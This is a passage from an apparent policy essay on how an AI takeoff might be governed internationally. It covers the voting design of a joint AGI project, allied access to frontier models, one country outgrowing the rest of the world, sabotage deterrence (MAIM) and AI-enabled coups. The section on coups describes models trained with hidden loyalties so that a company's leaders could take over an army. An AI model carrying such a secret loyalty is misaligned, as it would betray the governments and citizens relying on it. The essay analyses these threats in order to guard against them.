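| All nine founders | 67% | 87% | 9 |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 32% | 8 |

If all equity votes, the nine founders together have just enough votes to reach two-thirds, and the United States could block any decision. Everyone else together falls just short of the votes needed to block a major decision, so even if China bought all 23 percent, it could not stop one that the founders agreed on.

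If companies buy at least 22 of the 23 percent, the United States has two-thirds of the remaining votes by itself. Only the founders' rule, which lets any four founders block a major decision, could then stop it from releasing the weights. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block the release together, but no three of them could.

The draft treaty leaves out the founders' rule. If governments signed it as written and companies bought the shares, the United States could release weights, replace the developer and rewrite the treaty without any foreign votes. It might also have this power on the first day, before anyone had bought the 23 percent, unless unsold shares counted towards the total. Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes in addition to those of the United States.

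### A CERN, an Airbus and a supply-chain pact

Some proposals would treat allies more equally. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money for machines that no member could easily afford alone, gives each member state one vote and publishes its results. A "CERN for AI" could build shared computing clusters, adding a larger one whenever its members were satisfied with the last. But particle physics, unlike AI, has little military value today. Belfield considers a CERN-like project that included both the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, because each country would worry about espionage and military use.

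Middle powers could instead build AGI without the United States. Together they have Dutch lithography, East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in several countries. Forethought calls this an "Airbus for AGI", after the European planemaker. Airbus now sells more airliners than Boeing, but it began in 1970 and did not deliver more planes in a year until 2003.

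Such a project would start far behind the United States. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 percent of new AI compute since 2022, a quarter of the American share. Even if they pooled all their compute, they would need 14 to 18 months to reach America's present level at the growth rates used earlier. American companies also own many of the data centres in these countries. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. That would be €14 to €20 billion a year, about 2 percent of what the world now spends on AI chips and data centres. These countries would therefore gain more by using the threat of a separate project in negotiations than by running one during a takeoff.

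The largest existing pact is Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on the supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. The first seven included Japan and South Korea but neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

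Pax Silica does not pool frontier development. Its American organiser, Jacob Helberg, listed three projects in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026): a $50 million logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford and an economic zone in the Philippines. In November the United States, India and eight other countries agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). They planned five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

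The United States nevertheless wants loyalty in return. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed a looser statement on AI. The draft warned them against also joining China's rival framework, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, had already joined both. Pax Silica is not binding, so the United States could do little about this except withhold future benefits.

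The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* finds the pact more transactional than Biden's policies were and less focused on restricting access to frontier AI. Allies may find it easier to join on those terms, but they have less reason to expect special treatment.

### Which allies could use Mythos

The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models showed that an alliance with the US gives little protection against losing access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs. The order made no exception for Five Eyes countries. In Canada, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) described the order as sending shockwaves through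 the technology industry.

| June and July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The United States orders Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By 19 June | ENISA has lost access |
| 25 June | The European Commission announces that it has signed the Pax Silica declaration |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring wider access |

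The European Commission thus joined Pax Silica, an American technology pact, while a US order was keeping the EU's cybersecurity agency from using the American model Mythos. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) describes the first "trusted" users as American companies. Membership of Pax Silica evidently did not give governments priority access.

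Britain has had closer access than most countries. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 directly, and in December the US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on weaknesses AI had found in widely used cryptography. But a briefing does not enable a country to find other weaknesses itself, and Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods from the public.

Allies have good historical reasons not to rely on goodwill alone. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt promised Churchill that nuclear cooperation would continue after the war. Congress ended most of it in 1946. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958. By then Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs, whereas no American ally has anything comparable to offer in AI.

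### Widening the takeoff or the fence

A coalition spreads an AI takeoff to more countries if its members can build or improve frontier models themselves. If they only help keep chips and models away from outsiders, more countries enforce the restrictions, but no more take part in the takeoff. One way to tell the difference is to ask what an ally would still have if the United States cut off its access.

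| Arrangement | Who trains the largest models | What an ally keeps after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | American companies, as now | Nothing new |
| Belfield's partnership, network access | A joint cluster in the United States | Nothing |
| Belfield's partnership, shared weights | A joint cluster in the United States | A working model that gradually falls behind |
| Forethought's project | Companies under contract to it | Data centres on its soil and part of the key |
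| A CERN for AI | A shared laboratory | Published methods and trained staff |
| A project without the United States | The middle powers | Everything it has built |

A copy of a frontier model's weights would help an ally for a while. At the usual pace of progress, such a model is still good enough for most work after six months. In a takeoff it would fall behind far sooner, and the ally would need its own researchers and chips to keep improving it.

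A joint AI lab modelled on CERN would spread the takeoff most widely if it published everything, because companies in China could use its methods too. That access is also the main reason to expect governments to close the lab, or at least stop it from publishing, as AI research became more dangerous.

Under Forethought's project, countries would share control more than development. All frontier training would happen in one project, probably run by an American company, so the takeoff would be local to that project. But eight other governments would have a say in how the project used its lead. A country with no realistic chance of training its own frontier models may benefit more from sharing in a veto than from having a small laboratory.

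Allies would add little to the coalition's computing power. If every country except China gave all its AI compute to the American effort, the total would rise by a quarter, which is equal to two or three months of normal growth and probably less than one month of progress in capability. Allies lengthen the lead over China mainly by refusing to supply it with chips and chipmaking machines, so enforcing export controls is the most valuable contribution an ally can make. An ally would be wise to negotiate for a share of the technology before it starts enforcing them.

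### Why Washington might still share

The United States already has most of the compute and all the leading labs outside China, so it can reasonably ask what it would gain from sharing development. Belfield and Forethought both put cost-sharing near the top of their lists of benefits, but it matters less now that private investors pay for such large data centres.

Allies' leverage over the supply chain is a better reason for the United States to share frontier development. Forethought suggests that allies form a group before approaching Washington, then offer a guaranteed supply of chips and more factory capacity in exchange for votes. They could also threaten to restrict sales to the United States, supply China instead or ban their citizens from working on American AI. These threats are less credible than the offer because carrying them out would also hurt the allies.

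An agreement to share frontier development is difficult to time. If American leaders thought AI was about as important as electricity, they would have no reason to give up control of it. If they expected an intelligence explosion, they might make large sacrifices to avoid sabotage or war, but by then the allies would have less leverage because chips would already be in American data centres. Forethought considers the first situation more likely. Allies would do best to agree now on terms that take effect only if AI passes a defined threshold.

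Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan of that kind, in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month when AI reached set capabilities and invite other governments to draft treaties. Intelsat's interim agreements took two years from the American law that authorised the talks, which was fast for a treaty, so much of the text would have to be written before the pause began.

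### Leaks and slow votes

More members also mean more places to steal from. Suppose each founder has an independent 5 percent chance each year of losing what it holds to a spy. If all nine hold full copies of the weights, the chance that at least one copy leaks in a given year is 37 percent. If each instead holds one point on the curve that hides the key, a thief needs six points to recover the key, and the chance that six are stolen in a year is about one in a million.

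The second figure covers only the stored weights. Copies running in data centres across several countries would still be exposed to theft, and so would the training methods that staff know. Belfield would keep the joint cluster in the United States under American security, which is safer but gives allies less protection against being cut off. Any design has to trade the risk of theft against the risk of a cut-off. Excluding foreigners would not eliminate the risk of theft. Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British team, but several other Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project were American.

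Voting could slow the project too. If it produced a better model every month and the founders took two weeks to approve each one for internal use, six generations would take nine months instead of six, provided that research stopped during the votes. A project with a secure six-month lead could absorb that three-month delay, but one whose nearest rival was two months behind could lose its lead. The F-35's delays and cost overruns suggest that approval may take longer than two weeks.

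Some of the delay is deliberate, however. The founders would vote only on the few decisions where a mistake could be irreversible. Forethought also expects a project without close competitors to use its lead to pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion. The proposal's author has since become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because software alone may not produce a very large explosion and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

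### The view from outside the coalition

Beijing describes the existing pact as a bloc. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the AI supply chain. A joint AGI project would give China much more to object to. The nine founding countries have about 9 percent of the world's population, so most of the world's people would have no say in the project's major decisions.

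*Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first project to build AGI might gradually become a world government without anyone having chosen one. It favours a coalition of democracies with fixed votes, a time limit on the arrangement and large benefits for countries outside. A coalition is more legitimate than one president or one company, since its members would probably insist on checks on each other.

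Including allies might also make the project less frightening to China. An American president could order a surprise attack using advanced AI without telling many people, but would find it much harder to hide the plan from eight other governments. Belfield adds that a joint project would have to produce risk assessments and test results for its own members, and could give China redacted versions.

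The coalition would end the race among its own labs, but it could make the race with China worse. To remain in good standing, China would have to stop training frontier models while it was only months behind. It could buy equity, but never enough to block the founders. If it refused, it would lose all AI-related trade, which might include most manufactured goods once AI was built into them. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all trade heavily with China and would bear much of the economic loss. Enforcing the trade ban would be a major decision, so under the founders' rule those four could also block it.

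## How a takeoff in one country differs from a takeoff in one company

Allies that want a share of frontier AI have to bargain with the US government. An AI company can give them access, but its government can take that access away, as happened in June when ENISA lost access to Mythos. A leading country also differs from a leading company in several other ways that affect what the leader can do with its advantage and how hard others might try to stop it.

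### What a country has that a company lacks

The table compares a single company far ahead of everyone with a group of companies that share the lead under one government.

| | One company leads | One country's companies lead |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force and territory | Security guards, on land that a state polices | An army and a guarded border |
| Energy and factories | What it can buy or rent | Everything inside the border, through taxes, permits and emergency orders |
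| Authority over domestic rivals | None, though it can outcompete them or try to buy them | Laws, licences and courts |
| Internal checks | A board, investors, and staff who can resign | A legislature, courts and elections, where these work |
| Legitimacy | Customers choose the product, but nobody votes for the chief executive | Citizens may have voted for the government, but foreigners have not |
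| Bargaining with foreign states | Contracts that its government can override | Treaties, and the power to enforce them at home |

Armed force is the most lopsided of these. A company cannot defend a data centre against an army, and to build weapons that could, it would need factories and test sites that officials would probably notice. Energy is nearly as lopsided. Forecasters expect OpenAI to have five or six gigawatts at the end of 2026, a little over 1 percent of average American electricity generation.

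A company's internal checks on its leader are sometimes stronger than a state's. A company's board can dismiss its chief executive in an afternoon, whereas removing an American president takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate. But some founders are harder to remove than any president. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders cannot remove him.

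### Whether the difference is real

A sceptic could say that no company can have a lead of its own, because every company is inside a state that can coerce it. The US government got Anthropic to switch off its two best models in one evening. On this view, if a company's AI became decisive for national security, the government would take control of it, and foreign military planners would assume this before it happened. A company takeoff would then be only the first stage of a national one.

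But a state can depend on a company it cannot replace. In 2022 SpaceX refused a Ukrainian request to switch on its Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine was fighting for its survival and had no comparable network to use instead. The Pentagon, by contrast, could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI was close behind.

The East India Company, an extreme case, ruled much of India by the early nineteenth century with a private army larger than Britain's own. Parliament began to supervise it in 1773 but took over its territory only in 1858, after a rebellion. The company's army and territory were months from London by ship, while American police can reach most of an American AI company's staff and data centres the same day.

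A takeoff in one company therefore differs from a takeoff in one country for about as long as the government takes to notice and respond, which could be six weeks to ten months on the earlier estimates. The difference lasts longer only if interfering with the company would do too much damage. That could happen if the government relied on the company's AI to run the agencies that would have to intervene.

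### Outgrowing everyone else

The country leading in AI might not need to coerce others to dominate the world. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether that country could end up producing nearly all of the world's output simply by growing faster. Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and economic growth would be a way to gain one without breaking international norms. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

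Two economies growing at the same percentage rate normally keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AGI could change this once it can do physical as well as intellectual work. A country could then invest its output in more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to invest. In his simplest model, output at time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Each economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so the larger one always grows faster.

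If two economies that do not trade start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, and k is set so that they initially grow 6 and 4 percent a year, the larger one's share of world output rises to 69 percent after ten years and 93 percent after 16. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output before the end of year 17, so the model can describe only a limited period. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

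Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow on its own, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

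No country is self-sufficient, either. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its former level. The leader's share would not change, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He thinks gradual decoupling or a trade deal that the leader negotiates from strength is more plausible. In a sudden break, though, a leader that depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories could lose a larger fraction of its output than other countries. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its production while everyone else lost one-third, its share would fall to 43 percent.

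The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader, as they did with OpenAI's o1. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works. Selling AI abroad would also spread technology, because an American AI could tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that made America richer, against the wishes of its own companies and of voters who value trade with other democracies.

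A company with no close rival might do better than a country here, because it could refuse to sell to the German customer, whereas competing American companies would each fear losing that customer to the others. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI did all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. If that is right, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world unless others attacked or embargoed it.

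Members of a winning bloc might fear being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson doubts this fear would stop them. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an effort by the United States and its allies to exclude authoritarian countries. The lead could be temporary, since other countries would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Claiming resources in space might make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took 90 percent of the solar system's resources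 while it had 90 percent of world output could stay ahead indefinitely. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming celestial bodies, but a country that powerful might ignore it.

### Thirty percent a year

Suppose a country with 25 percent of world output grows 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows 3 percent. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's starts at one-third and multiplies by 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The country has half of world output after about 4.7 years, when the ratio reaches 1, and 90 percent after about 14 years, when it reaches 9. The table also shows what happens if technology spreads and the rest of the world grows faster, and it includes a company that starts with 1 percent of world output and also grows 30 percent a year.

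| Growth in the rest of the world | Country reaches half | Country reaches 90 percent | Company reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.7 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| 15% | 9 years | 27 years | 37 years |
| 25% | 28 years | 84 years | 117 years |

In the first row, the other countries are about 50 percent richer after 14 years, even though they have lost their importance in the world economy. Their governments might therefore find it hard to persuade voters that anything was wrong.

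The result depends heavily on how long other countries take to catch up. If after six months they also started growing at 30 percent a year, the leading country's share would level off at 27 percent. If they took five years, it would level off at 52 percent. A lead of four to seven months, about what American models have over Chinese ones, would therefore make little difference at this growth rate unless something kept foreign economies from using AI.

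A company would have to grow much faster than a country because it starts so much smaller. To go from 1 percent of world output to half in 4.7 years, it would have to grow about 173 percent a year. In an appendix, Davidson imagines a company that monopolises frontier AI, acquires $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital, and then keeps its monopoly for another nine months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake it in those nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, since the company would already have gone through a software takeoff. He still thinks it unlikely that a company could outgrow the world, and the government would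 have strong military reasons to stop it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Foreign governments might intervene before the leading country's takeoff has gone far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

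If only one country had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would rather disrupt the project early. They probably could, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect. Knowing this, each country would have a reason to hold back or accept limits.

Sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying, then secretly tamper with training runs or chips. If that failed, it might openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with malware and finally with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and develop ways to inspect them. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would see it being built and treat it as a bid for dominance.

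Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence rests on conditions that AI lacks. A missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in steps each too small to justify a war. A victim of sabotage can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may not be believable either. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to carrying out the threat.

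Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is closer to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme than to mutual assured destruction. MAIM aims to prevent rather than retaliate, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They do propose a red line, which is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. They add that less precise lines can also deter, since nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a war.

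Two other objections are harder to answer. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND argue that a country gains little by giving in, because stopping its programme would leave it about as badly off as having a rival wreck it. David Abecassis argues that fully automated research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer Rehman that even a determined racer would have to devote resources to protecting itself, which would reveal its intentions. They answer Abecassis that, under most forecasts, rivals would have months or years. The theory fails if those forecasts of takeoff speed are wrong.

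MAIM also works differently against a country than against a company. China could set back the whole American effort by sabotaging one company if that company were far ahead, but if several shared the lead, the next one would take over after the within-country lag. If Chinese agents had crippled Anthropic on 9 November 2026, OpenAI would have restored the American lead eight days later. China would have to attack all the leading companies at once, which is closer to an act of war against the United States. Partial damage would also achieve little, because in the earlier growth model, with λ at one half, a saboteur would have to destroy three-quarters of a company's compute to halve its research speed.

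A national takeoff is therefore harder to stop with limited sabotage and more likely to provoke a larger attack. A rival could respond less violently by stealing the leading country's model weights. In a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts this theft as sabotage because it shrinks the gap between the two countries.

### Keeping a lead secret

A company that pulled ahead in secret might provoke less reaction than a national project. Training AI models is normal business, and foreign governments would see no presidential speech or guarded desert site to alarm them. They also could not respond to progress they had not noticed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM needs countries to observe each other's progress and that this is harder than its authors admit. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence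 Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage can prevent superintelligence only if rivals can detect and stop some earlier stage.

But discovering a takeoff late could be worse than discovering it early. Suppose a rival is willing to spend six weeks on covert sabotage and another six on open cyberattacks before it considers missiles. If it notices a six-month takeoff at the start, it can try both and still have three months left. If it notices after four months, it has only two months left, which is too short for both, so it has to skip steps or give up.

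The Chinese government might also not believe that only a company held the lead. If Chinese spies learned of the lead before American officials did, the US government's truthful denials would sound like lies. A national project would alarm China sooner, but the US government could offer inspections or agree to limits. A company could also invite inspectors, but it could not promise that the government would not take the technology for itself.

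Secrecy probably makes an early attack less likely and a late, violent one more likely. It helps the leader most in a very short takeoff, when rivals would have little time to react anyway.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that people should always be involved in military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

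Trump told NBC that the US and China wanted "at least minimum guardrails" on superintelligence, but said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He said the same day that he would not let strong regulation suppress the technology. His administration had announced tighter chip controls three days earlier.

The Shenzhen agreement concerns the use of AI in war. It does not limit how fast either country may develop AI or how much research AI may do, so both could obey it throughout a takeoff. Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead.

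An agreement from September is more relevant to a takeoff. At their Washington summit, Trump and Xi set up regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Bessent expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

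Days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had publicly said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out. A takeoff might not count as an incident if nothing went wrong. Washington also cannot warn Beijing about something an American company has not disclosed. The channel would therefore be more useful if a government were supervising the takeoff.

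Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. An official who already knows their counterpart is more likely to believe that a runaway model was an accident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Seizing power at home

The people in charge of a takeoff could also use its results to seize power in their own country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, think such a coup would most likely come from the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state or military officials, and could happen even in an established democracy. Dictators today still need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse their orders. AI that could do those jobs would remove that protection.

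The report identifies three dangers. AI workers might be loyal to one leader rather than to the law. Someone might train a hidden loyalty into a model that others then use. And a few people might keep exclusive access to an AI that is superhuman at designing weapons, planning or hacking. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) covers three ways of using these advantages: taking over the existing armed forces, building a private force, and winning an election and then dismantling the checks on power.

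A company's leaders and a head of state would start with nearly opposite strengths. The company's leaders control the models and employ people who can alter them, but they have no weapons and no lawful power to command anyone. Their best chance of seizing power would probably be to make the models they sold to the army secretly loyal to them. If that worked, they could take over an existing army instead of building one. They would have to hide the loyalty from their own researchers, security staff and auditors, and from the government's testers.

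A head of state already commands the army and police. A president could gradually replace officials and soldiers with obedient AI and call each replacement an efficiency measure, and much of this might be legal. But a president depends on others to build the AI, and they might refuse or speak out, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. An alliance between a president and the chief executive of an AI company would be the most dangerous case, because it would combine command of the army and police with the ability to build the AI.

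Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share access to their best models with several other parties. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which is possible only if several companies are near the frontier. Suppose each supplier has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden loyalty in its models, and a plotter needs to control most of an army's systems. With one supplier, the plotter has a 10 percent chance of controlling enough. With three suppliers that each provide a third of the systems, at least two would have to be loyal to the same plotter. Even if every disloyal supplier served the same plotter, the chance would be only 2.8 percent. But the chance that at least one supplier is disloyal rises to 27 percent, and one might be enough to do serious damage.

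A national lead shared among several suppliers protects much less against a head of state than against a company's leaders, because a head of state can put pressure on all the suppliers at once. A seizure of power by either would also affect the outgrowth argument. Davidson expects competition inside the United States to spread technology abroad through sales, but a small group that had seized the American government could stop those sales and use the whole economy to outgrow other countries.

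### What competitors may agree to

If the leading companies became worried about a takeoff, they might want to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work could go ahead without one.

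American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and customers who prove such an agreement can win three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. But plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are not enough.

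| Action | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|
| One company pauses training on its own | Lawful |
| Several leaders separately say they favour a slowdown | Lawful in itself, though plaintiffs may cite it as evidence of an agreement |
| Companies jointly ask Congress to require a pause | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| Companies share research on preventing accidents | Usually lawful, but riskier if they also share prices or launch dates |
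| Companies agree to delay their next models by three months | High risk, even if the aim is safety |
| Congress orders all of them to delay | Lawful for the companies, which have to obey |

Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act could give companies some protection from antitrust law, but a general exemption looks less likely. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The White House accord, which the companies signed 11 days after the suit, does not limit how fast anyone develops models.

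A single company with a large lead can pause without anyone else's agreement, because its chief executive can order it. Pausing is harder when several companies share the lead. The typical lag among American companies is three and a half months, so a leader that paused alone for that long would probably lose first place at home. If all the leading American companies paused together for that long, their ranking would stay the same, and the country would probably still be slightly ahead of China, which typically lags by six and a half months.

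Each company is therefore free to pause on its own, but companies risk a lawsuit if they agree to pause together, even though a joint pause would set each of them back less. Only the government can remove that legal risk, and it would have to do so before the takeoff, because even a law passed quickly could take longer than the pause itself.
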